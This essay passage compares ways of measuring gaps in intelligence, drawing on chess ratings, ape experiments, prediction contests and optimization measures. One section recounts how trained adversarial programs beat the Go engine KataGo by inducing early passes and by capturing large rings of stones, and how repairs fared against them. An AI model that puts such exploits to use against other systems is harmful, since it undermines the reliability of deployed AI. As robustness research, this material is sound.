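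Draws cause a different problem, because they pull the expected score towards 50 percent. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports a test in which a January 2026 version of Stockfish won 8,937 games against leading engines, lost 1,358 and drew 16,705. It won 6.6 games for every loss, but with draws included it scored 64 percent, which is a lead of only 100 rating points. Without the draws, the lead would be 327 points.

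The same compression shrinks the rating gains reported for new engine versions. The Stockfish team reports that version 18 wins four times as many game pairs against version 17 as it loses, yet gains at most 46 rating points. A game pair is two games from the same opening, with each engine playing White once. As engines make fewer mistakes, they draw more games against each other, so improvements that once added hundreds of points may add only dozens.

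Some rating programs correct for draws by assuming how often equal players draw. The more common such draws are, the stronger the evidence a win gives that the winner is the better player. In *CCRL question re bayeselo*, Kaufman (2023) argued that CCRL's assumption was out of date and that correcting it would spread the ratings significantly. Changing the assumption can therefore widen the rating gaps between engines even if they play no new games.

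### How high could a rating go?

In *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), notes for a University at Buffalo seminar on chess ratings, Regan derives an upper limit on ratings. He calls a way of playing "top-class" if it can expect at least 25 percent of the points against every possible opponent, including a perfect one. An opponent who takes the other 75 percent would be rated about 191 points higher. So if the best engine is top-class, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above it.

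Regan thinks it plausible that the best engines already meet this standard if they have two hours per game plus 30 seconds per move. They would also have to vary their moves a little, since an opponent who knew every reply in advance could steer the game towards a mistake. Assuming that engines do meet the standard, he puts the limit in the 3800s. He has not shown that an engine could hold a perfect player to 75 percent, and nobody has a perfect player to test it against.

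In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Frederic Friedel (2026), a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, argues that draws limit how high chess ratings can go. He reasons that chess is a draw with good play, so two sufficiently strong players can never beat each other, and he expects this to happen at a rating of around 4000. Experts almost universally believe that chess is a draw, but nobody has proved it, and Friedel gives no calculation for the 4000 figure.

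Sixteen days after Friedel's article, Banks's update listed sixteen engines above 4000 in Fischer Random, the form of shuffled chess in which Stockfish had 4093. Friedel was writing about ordinary chess, and his 4000 belongs to a different list, so the update does not refute him. But it shows that a rating of 4000 means little unless the lists share a zero point.

Regan has also tried to estimate the rating of perfect play from the moves themselves. An engine analyses thousands of human games and records how often each player chose the engine's top-rated move and how much worse the player's other moves were. Both measures improve roughly in a straight line as ratings rise, so extending the line to a perfect result should give the rating of a perfect player.

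| Basis of the estimate | Rating of perfect play |
|---|---|
| Choosing the engine's favourite move every time | Above 5000 |
| No errors, straight line, games from late 2024 | 3193 |
| No errors, curved line, games from January 2025 | About 3500 |
| Online blitz, in Chess.com ratings | Above 4600 |
| Rising share of draws between engines, according to a reader of Friedel's article | 3700–3800 |

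The first estimate is too high because strong engines choose the same move only about 75 percent of the time, so a perfect player would not match any one of them on every move. If Regan uses 75 percent as the target, the estimate falls between 3500 and 4000, the range he considers reasonable. He also suggests that the blitz figure may correspond to about 3800, after allowing for the lower quality of blitz games and Chess.com's higher ratings.

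The estimate of 3193 can't be right if engine ratings are roughly comparable with human ones, since the best engines are rated hundreds of points higher. Regan traces such discrepancies to the engine that evaluates the moves. It runs in a limited mode, with a strength of about 3100 to 3200, so that it can get through so many games. When a player is stronger than this engine, it may count a brilliant move as an error. Regan finds that his method works well up to about 3100 and then reaches "a horizon of noise".

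The highest human rating is 2882, so the method can usually distinguish a human from an engine, but it can't measure how far above 3100 an engine is. A stronger judge would raise the 3100 limit, but Regan's 200-point limit would remain. Both are limits of chess as a measuring instrument. If a superintelligence and Stockfish could always draw with each other, their ratings would be equal, however much more the superintelligence could do outside chess.

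### Playing without a rook

An engine that would win almost every even game can give its opponent a head start by removing one of its own pieces. People then win often enough for the results to be informative. Regan's limit does not apply to such games, because the engine begins in a position that a perfect opponent would win. Two engines that always drew with each other could differ in how large a head start they could give a human and still win.

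On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play special versions of the chess engine Leela. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, Leela started without a rook in 31 of the 38 games. Each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money gave them a reason to try. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

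Leela won 18 of these games, drew 8 and lost 5. It scored 71 percent against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which gives a performance rating of 2321. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since 12 of the 17 human players were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. Every human winner had an accuracy of at least 97 percent on Lichess's measure.

Leela had done much better in blitz games without a rook. The table compares the Jerusalem games with blitz games Leela had played online since February 2025 against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

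| Time for the human | Opponents' average rating | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |
| Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |

Leela without a rook performed 27 points above Carlsen's record rating in blitz and 561 points below it in the slow games. Since Leela moved quickly in both, most of the 588-point difference probably comes from the extra time its opponents had to find good moves. The Leela Chess Zero project notes that the usual estimate for the benefit of slow play is around 500 points. The gap between a human and an engine at chess therefore depends on how long the human may think.

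Some of the difference may come from the opponents. Against the nine titled players in Jerusalem, Leela's performance was 2417, almost 100 points higher than against the whole field. According to the project, Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50 percent, so it often allows an early draw when the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose. This is another case where a single rating does not describe a player's results against all opponents.

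Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, found that a larger handicap helped him less than he expected. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that he lost 14–2 when the chess bot Leela started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. Leela's lead fell from 338 rating points to 130, but it had better hardware in the rook match, so the extra handicap may have been worth more than these 208 points. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin did better than Nakamura against Leela without a knight, but in slow chess. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* reports that he won two games, lost one and drew five.

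Converting each missing piece into rating points gives inconsistent ratings for Leela. Blass's discussion *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat* includes a table that equates starting without a knight to losing 800 points, and without a rook to losing 1,250. The Leela project estimates that in slow chess its bot would break even against players rated about 2600 if the bot started without a knight, and about 2400 if it started without a rook. Adding the lost points back gives an unhandicapped Leela a rating of 3400 from the knight estimate and 3650 from the rook estimate. The champion is 518 points below the first rating and 768 below the second.

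These figures differ because the value of a piece in rating points depends on how strong the players are. An extra knight decides nearly every game between champions, but it may hardly affect who wins between beginners, who often lose pieces by accident. The developers have also trained and tuned these versions of Leela for handicap games, in which it creates complicated positions that lead opponents into mistakes. A version that was equally good at ordinary chess but worse at provoking human errors could not give up as much material and still do as well.

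### The 2026 challenges

In early 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could win a series of 30 blitz games against its engine, Leela. Leela started each game without its queen, and the human started without a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move.

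Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won the prize. He beat the bot 20–14 overall after losing more than he won on his first day. Felix Xie came closest of the others, losing 32–25. Xiong said earlier practice against another Leela bot had helped him, so these results partly measure how well people have learned to play this opponent.

The same games gave Leela four different performance ratings, depending on which list supplied its opponents' ratings.

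| Rating list | Leela's performance |
|---|---|
| FIDE blitz | 2582 |
| FIDE slow chess | 2614 |
| Lichess blitz | 2860 |
| Chess.com blitz | 3036 |

Leela's play was the same in all four rows, but its performance rating varies by 454 points, equivalent to more than a 10-to-1 advantage. Without the extra second per move, its rating was more than 100 points higher on every list.

In March the project began a second challenge, in which Leela starts without both knights. The organisers consider this a slightly larger handicap than exchanging a queen for a knight, but Leela's early results were almost as good. They point out that Leela uses a neural network trained for this handicap, whereas in the queenless version it had to use one trained to play without a rook. Results at a given handicap therefore also depend on how much the engine has trained for it.

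### From beginner to champion to engine

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's rating at about 800. Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882 is 2082 points higher. In July 2020, the best engine on a Swedish rating list had 3558, only 676 points above Carlsen's record. The table shows the gap ratio for this and later figures, with the beginner in place of the ape. Calculating the ratio involves subtracting human ratings from engine ratings as if they were on the same scale.

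| Middle player | Engine rating | Lower gap | Upper gap | Upper gap divided by lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion, 2882 | 3558, Swedish list, 2020 | 2,082 | 676 | 0.32 |
| Champion, 2882 | 3792, CCRL blitz, 2026 | 2,082 | 910 | 0.44 |
| Champion, 2882 | 4093, CCRL Fischer Random, 2026 | 2,082 | 1,211 | 0.58 |
| Average player, 1500 | 3792, CCRL blitz, 2026 | 700 | 2,292 | 3.3 |

On all three lists, the engines are closer to the champion than the champion is to the beginner, even though the lists have different zeros. If CCRL points are stretched as much as those of the Computer Chess Index, the ratio in the second row is only 0.24. But if the middle point is an average player instead of a champion, the gap between that player and the engines is more than three times the gap between that player and the beginner. Most adults don't play chess, so even a player rated 1500 is well above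 a typical human.

The lower figures are also poorly supported. FIDE does not publish ratings below 1400 (FIDE, 2023), so the official list stops 600 points above the beginner's rating. The 2,082-point gap between beginner and champion would mean odds of about 160,000 to 1 in the champion's favor. Beginners and champions don't play each other enough to check those odds, so the gap is calculated by adding up many smaller ones.

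The same distances look different when measured by the years machines took to cross them. According to AI Impacts, machines took about 49 years to go from beginner to champion, and may have reached beginner level almost as soon as they could play a complete game. The date for reaching beginner level comes from a 1999 diagram whose sources AI Impacts could not find. The number of years reflects how hard it was to build a stronger machine, which need not be proportional to how much better it plays.

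These distances cannot be compared with the distance from an ape to a human. An ape that touched squares on a screen could perhaps make legal moves, but without understanding the game, it would choose them at random. It would lose to almost any beginner who knew the rules, and if it never scored a point, the Elo formula would place it infinitely far below its opponents. Researchers could give random play a finite rating by using a chain of very weak programs to link it to the rated players. But a pigeon or a pair of dice would get the same rating, so the number would not measure the ape's intelligence.

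A beginner can't represent the ape either, because the gap between a beginner and a champion is within one species, and much of it comes from years of practice.

### Why a point is worth different amounts elsewhere

Under this formula, a lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of 64 percent in any game, but the difference in skill that produces this lead depends on the game. Suppose a player wins 64 percent of games and draws none. If the organisers count each best-of-three match as one game, the same player wins 70 percent of them, and the lead grows from 100 points to 151. The player's skill has not changed, but a longer contest makes an upset less likely.

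Luck limits how far apart players' ratings can be. If a coin toss decides half of all games, even a player who always wins the other half scores only 75 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 191 points. No difference in skill can produce a larger lead. A 200-point lead at chess therefore can't be treated as the same difference in intelligence as a 200-point lead at poker.

Public chatbot rankings, such as LMArena, fit a similar formula to people's votes. A user sends a request to two unnamed models and chooses the better answer. A 400-point lead means that, ignoring ties, users prefer the higher-rated model's answers about ten times as often as the other's. If most requests are easy for both models, the votes may depend on style, and the gap can stay small even if only one model can solve hard problems. Harder requests could widen the gap without any change to the models. A chatbot's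 rating of 1500 therefore can't be compared with a chess player's, and its lead over another chatbot can't be converted into chess points.

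## Whether one mind can predict or outdo another

A lead in chess points has no equivalent in other games or in ordinary life. Some theorists instead compare two minds by whether one can foresee the other's mistakes or improve on its moves. This comparison needs no common unit, so it could apply to any two minds that face the same problem.

### Relative efficiency

Yudkowsky calls this kind of advantage efficiency. According to *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, an agent is efficient relative to you within a domain if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. It is epistemically efficient if you can't tell in which direction its estimates will be wrong, and instrumentally efficient if its strategy serves its goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of.

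An efficient agent can still be wrong, but you can't predict the direction of its error. For example, a superintelligence could not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. If you expected it to guess 10 percent too low because hydrogen atoms are light and easy to overlook, it would have thought of that too and already corrected its estimate.

Short-term share prices are the usual example of epistemic efficiency. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he likes Super Mario. The sellers know about the game too, and people who trade on a piece of knowledge move the price until that knowledge is no longer profitable. The price may turn out to be too high or too low, but hardly anyone can predict which.

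Their example of instrumental efficiency is Magnus Carlsen. When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, most people should doubt their own analysis. He is efficient relative to them but not relative to Stockfish, which can find better moves than his. A player only moderately stronger than you will usually beat you, but will sometimes make a blunder that you correctly recognise. Efficiency is therefore a sign of a large gap in skill, as is winning after starting without a rook, but it doesn't show how large the gap is.

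The Arbital entry calls an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain "almost surely superintelligent". Companies don't meet this standard. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, because many investors had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake.

### Christiano's objection

In the comments on the entry, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that nothing important changes at this threshold. He argued that an AI that is smarter than people in some ways can already be dangerous or economically valuable, and that neither the danger nor the value changes in kind when it becomes smarter in every way. He thought the threshold affected only how hard it would be for people to do anything useful. In his view, efficiency is enough to produce many interesting effects, but almost none of them require it.

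Yudkowsky replied that the concept of efficiency is useful in arguments. People often predict that a powerful AI will pursue its goal by a particular plan, even though they could think of a better one themselves. An efficient AI won't choose the worse plan. He also thought that enough cognitive power would very plausibly make an AI efficient, and that the concept distinguishes superintelligences from weaker things such as companies.

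This is a good defence of the concept, but it doesn't answer Christiano's main point. Yudkowsky himself conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. If Christiano is right, the threshold can still help rank two gaps, but the gap that crosses it need not have greater consequences than the one that doesn't.

### Putting the two gaps in order

Suppose a superintelligence is efficient relative to people in every domain, while people are not efficient relative to apes in every domain. The gap between the superintelligence and people then crosses a threshold that the gap between people and apes does not, so it is larger in this sense. This comparison does not require deciding how far apart to place the scores.

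| Is the superintelligence efficient relative to people? | Are people efficient relative to apes? | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Superintelligence–human |
| No | Yes | Human–ape |
| Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| No | No | Undecided |

The words "in every domain" make this test very strict, because the second answer becomes no if apes outdo people in even one. Researchers have looked for such domains in rapid memory and simple competitive games.

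### Chimpanzees and briefly shown numbers

*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes tests of three chimpanzee mothers and their young, which had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared in scattered places and white squares soon covered them. The test-taker then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Touching the squares in random order would succeed once in 120 attempts on average.

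The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest time is too brief for the eyes to move around the screen. Nine university students did worse as the time got shorter, and so did a chimpanzee called Ai, who scored below the students' average. Her son Ayumu did about equally well at all three speeds and clearly beat the students at the two faster ones. At 210 milliseconds he was right about 79 percent of the time, far more often than any of the students.

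But Ayumu had far more practice than the students. After long training, he took ten test sessions of 50 trials, while each student took one session. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practise, and their accuracy rose to match Ayumu's. An agent is efficient relative to another if it does at least as well, so this result removes the evidence that people fall short of chimpanzees on the five-numeral test.

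In a harder version, nine numerals appear, and the other eight vanish as soon as the test-taker touches the first. At the age of five and a half, Ayumu got more than 80 percent of these trials right and took only about 0.67 seconds to touch the first numeral. As of 2014, nobody had shown that a person could match both his speed and accuracy. This may be an area where people are less efficient than apes, although the evidence comes from one exceptional chimpanzee, and fewer people have had the chance to practise this version.

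### Chimpanzees in a guessing game

Martin, Bhui and colleagues studied a contest in which one player has to predict the other (*Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, 2014). Two players each press left or right without seeing the other's choice. The Matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the Mismatcher wins if they differ.

Game theory predicts how often good players will press each button. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the Matcher gets 4 for a match on the left and 1 for a match on the right. If the Mismatcher presses right 80 percent of the time, the Matcher averages 0.8 from either button (4 × 0.2 or 1 × 0.8), so favoring one brings no gain. If the Mismatcher presses right only two thirds of the time, the Matcher can average 1.33 by always pressing left.

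Six chimpanzees, again three mothers with their offspring, played three versions of the game for cubes of apple. The table shows how often the Mismatchers pressed right.

| Matcher's pay for a left match, compared with a right match | Predicted | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 3 times as much | 75% | 73% |
| 4 times as much | 80% | 79% |

Sixteen Japanese students and twelve men from the village of Bossou in Guinea played the third version. The students pressed buttons for 1-yen rewards, while the men placed bottle caps upright or upside down and earned sums substantial by local standards. Averaged over both roles, people's choices were 13.5 percentage points from the equilibrium and the chimpanzees' were 2 points from it. The difference remained when Martin and colleagues counted only the chimpanzees' first 400 trials, to match the number the students played.

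Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may have kept skills for competition that humans lost as their brains specialised in language. In *Like chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), pigeons (Columba livia domestica) match and Nash equilibrate*, Hachiga, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) found that pigeons also reach the Nash equilibrium. So did a simple model of learning from reward, which suggests that no special understanding of the opponent is necessary. Hachiga and colleagues expect most animals to do as well as chimpanzees.

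People may fail because they look for patterns that aren't there. *Game Theory Metrics of Human Choice Behavior*, a thesis that repeated the human experiment, found that players tended to switch buttons after a win and stay after a loss. The thesis attributes this to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that past results of a random process affect the next one, and argues that this reasoning is a sign of higher cognitive ability. That may be true, but an opponent could still use the habit to predict a player's choices.

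None of these chimpanzees played against a person, so the experiment does not show that an ape can exploit human habits. An ape plausibly could, because the chimpanzees responded more strongly than people to their opponents' earlier choices. This result excludes a quarter of the chimpanzees' sessions, in which an animal greatly favoured one side of the screen. *Game theory without theory* describes games between people and pigeons, so contests between species are feasible.

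If apes could beat people at this game, pigeons probably could too. People would then not be efficient relative to either animal, so the relation would put the human–pigeon gap and the human–ape gap in the same class. Because the relation requires efficiency in every domain, people would fail to meet it by losing one button-pressing game, despite their advantages in language, science and almost everything else. One could ignore such a narrow domain, or count the share of domains in which people are efficient, but either approach would require deciding how to divide up and weight the domains.

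### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad players

The other premise is that a superintelligence would be efficient relative to people. Programs that play the board game Go are a useful test case because they are far better than people at one well-defined task. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. These attacking programs learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up how its neural network would respond to any position.

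The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games that followed.

A second attacker exploited a more serious flaw. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. The attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which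 can take more than an hour.

The attackers play Go badly. KataGo beats human professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attackers, and the attackers beat KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring trick by studying an attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

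KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others. For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. The table shows how newly trained ring attackers did against the repaired programs. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research.

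| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

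Each repair worked well against the attacks it was designed for, and some repairs meant that new attacks took more computation to find. But the new attacks were mostly variations on the same ring. They looked alike to people, who found them no harder to defend against. Another attacker exploited a different flaw, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

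One commenter on the Arbital entry argued that a superintelligence must be efficient at every task because, by definition, it predicts its own errors better than people do, and it corrects any error it can predict. KataGo shows that superhuman performance at a task does not guarantee that a system predicts its own errors better than people do. It is much better than people at Go, but people who know how to exploit its weakness can foresee a mistake that KataGo cannot.

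A reasonable reply is that KataGo is a fixed program with a single skill. It can't read about the ring attack or change its strategy after losing to it, as a superintelligence presumably could. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any known attack is easy. The Go results are therefore better evidence against assuming that a superintelligence would be efficient than against the possibility that one could be.

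People who play KataGo without such tricks treat it as efficient. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a match with a two-stone head start in each game, as the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reports in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns.

The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), puts the head start at about 17 points and says Shin protected it in the second game by leaving as little open space as possible. It adds that strong players try to avoid fighting KataGo because, when it starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, they can be almost certain it has an answer ready. Trusting KataGo in this way is sensible in ordinary positions, but badly misplaced when it is building a ring. Whether KataGo counts as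 efficient depends on whether we treat Go as one domain or several.

The answer also depends on which tools people may use. KataGo had been public for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before a computer found them. Training the ring attacker took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo. If people may use computers, they are more likely to find weaknesses in a superintelligence, but they also easily beat Ayumu, since a camera can record nine numerals in an instant. If they may not, the superintelligence is more likely to be efficient relative to people, and people are less likely to be efficient relative to apes. The rule about tools could therefore determine which row of the table of possible answers applies.

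### Hibbard's prediction contest

The game the chimpanzees played has a mathematical counterpart. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Bill Hibbard proposed measuring a program's intelligence by the opponents it learns to predict. In each round, a predictor and an evader each choose 0 or 1, with access to all earlier choices. The predictor tries to match the evader's choice, and the evader tries to prevent this. The predictor wins if, from some round onwards, it always matches the evader.

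An evader that endlessly repeats 0, 1, 1 loses to any predictor that looks for repeating patterns. A more sophisticated evader can run a copy of the predictor and choose the opposite of what it predicts. That evader never loses a round, but it needs enough time to do all the predictor's calculations. So every predictor a computer can run has some evader that beats it.

A predictor can also use extra time to win. It can list all the evaders that work within a certain time limit, cross off those that don't match its opponent's choices so far, and predict what the first one left would choose next. Each wrong prediction crosses off at least one candidate, so if the opponent is tenth on the list, the predictor makes at most nine mistakes in total.

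Hibbard sorted evaders into levels by how much running time they may use, and scored a predictor by the highest level at which it beats every evader. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021), Alexander and Hibbard kept the idea that a predictor is more intelligent if it beats evaders whose running times grow faster, but called Hibbard's way of numbering the growth rates somewhat arbitrary.

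Growth here means how the running time rises as the game goes on. After n rounds, one evader might need n² steps to make its next choice, and another might need 2^n. After 10 rounds, the first needs 100 steps and the second 1,024. After 20 rounds, the first needs 400 and the second over a million. Alexander and Hibbard consider several ways to rank such growth rates, including "big O" notation from computer science, which ignores constant factors, so a predictor gains nothing by running the same method a thousand times faster.

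Ranking predictors by which evaders they can beat puts them in order but does not fix the distances between them. Suppose an ape could beat every evader up to growth rate n, a human up to n² and a machine up to 2^n. If these are levels 1, 2 and 3, the ratio of the human-machine gap to the ape-human gap is 1. But n³, n⁴ and n⁵ also lie between the human and the machine, and adding a level for each raises the ratio to 4. Adding levels between n and n² would lower it again.

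Real minds would probably all end up near the bottom of this scale. If a predictor has a fixed amount of memory, an evader can simulate it with about the same effort in every round. An ape's brain and a data centre that never grows both have fixed memory, so both lose to evaders whose running times grow very slowly. The contest can separate idealised programs with unlimited memory, but it is poor at distinguishing an ape from a superintelligence.

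### Bits of optimization power

Instead of comparing two minds with each other, we can compare each of them with blind chance. Yudkowsky proposed such a measure in a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*. We list all the possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's own preferences, and count how many are at least as good as the one the agent achieved:

optimization power = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one achieved)

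The result is in bits. An agent that achieves one of the best 8 outcomes out of 1,024 scores log₂(1,024/8) = 7 bits. Someone choosing at random would need 2⁷, or 128, tries on average to do as well, and each extra bit doubles that number.

Suppose an ape, a human and a machine each choose one of 1,024 routes for gathering fruit, and all three want as much fruit as possible for the least walking. The ape's route is in the best 256, the human's is in the best 32 and the machine's is the best of all. Now suppose a more detailed map shows 3,840 additional routes, all better than the ape's and worse than the human's.

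| | Ape | Human | Machine | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits, 1,024 routes | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Bits, 4,864 routes | 0.25 | 7.25 | 12.25 | 0.7 |

All three take the same routes as before, but the larger gap is now between human and ape. This result depends on which routes the new map adds. If they were all worse than the ape's, every score would rise by the same amount and the gap ratio would stay at 1.7. Each gap depends on the ratio of two counts, the number of options at least as good as the lower result and the number at least as good as the higher one. On the first map these counts are 256 for the ape and 32 for the human, a ratio of 8, which makes a gap of 3 bits. Whoever lists the options can therefore change the gaps by changing these counts. The number of options also limits the highest possible score, which is 10 bits for 1,024 routes.

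Yudkowsky described intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, so it depends on the resources an agent uses as well as on its optimization power. An agent that tries 128 random routes and keeps the best typically exerts about 7 bits of optimization power without any insight.

### Search efficiency in cells and animals

The philosopher Robert Chis-Ciure and the biologist Michael Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, put that cost at the centre of their measure. They treat intelligence as the efficiency of a search through a space of possible states:

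search efficiency = log₁₀(cost of a random search / cost of the agent's search)

A score of 3 means that the agent reaches its goal using a thousandth of the resources that a random search would need. Chis-Ciure and Levin apply the measure to living things that psychologists rarely test, including amoebae that move towards a chemical signal and flatworms that lose their heads in water containing barium, then grow new ones that tolerate it. Levin interprets this regrowth as solving a problem, because the worm has to change the activity of the right genes out of a very large number.

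The score depends heavily on how many genes count as options. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a worm takes 1,000 tries to find the right set of five genes. If it chooses from 100 genes, there are about 75 million possible sets and its score is 4.9. If it chooses from 20,000, there are about 27 billion billion possible sets and its score is 16.4, even though it has done exactly the same thing.

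The problem is less serious when several agents do the same task, because the length of the random search cancels out when we subtract one score from another. Suppose an ape needs 1,000 tries to open a puzzle box, a human 10 and a machine 1. The human then leads the ape by 2 and the machine leads the human by 1, however many ways there are to handle the box, so the gap ratio is 0.5. This improves on optimization power, whose gaps can change with the list of options even on the same task.

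This comparison requires the agents to have the same options. A person who can pick up a screwdriver has options that an ape without one lacks, and a machine might redesign the box. If each agent has its own space of options, each also has its own random search, and the random-search terms no longer cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference between a worm's 16.4 for choosing genes and a person's score for opening a box is therefore not useful.

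Researchers must also choose what counts as a cost. Chis-Ciure and Levin interpret it as physical work, which makes sense for an amoeba with little energy to spare. If the cost is energy, an AI that opened the box on its first try but used a hundred times as much energy as the person would score 2 points lower, and the upper gap would be negative.
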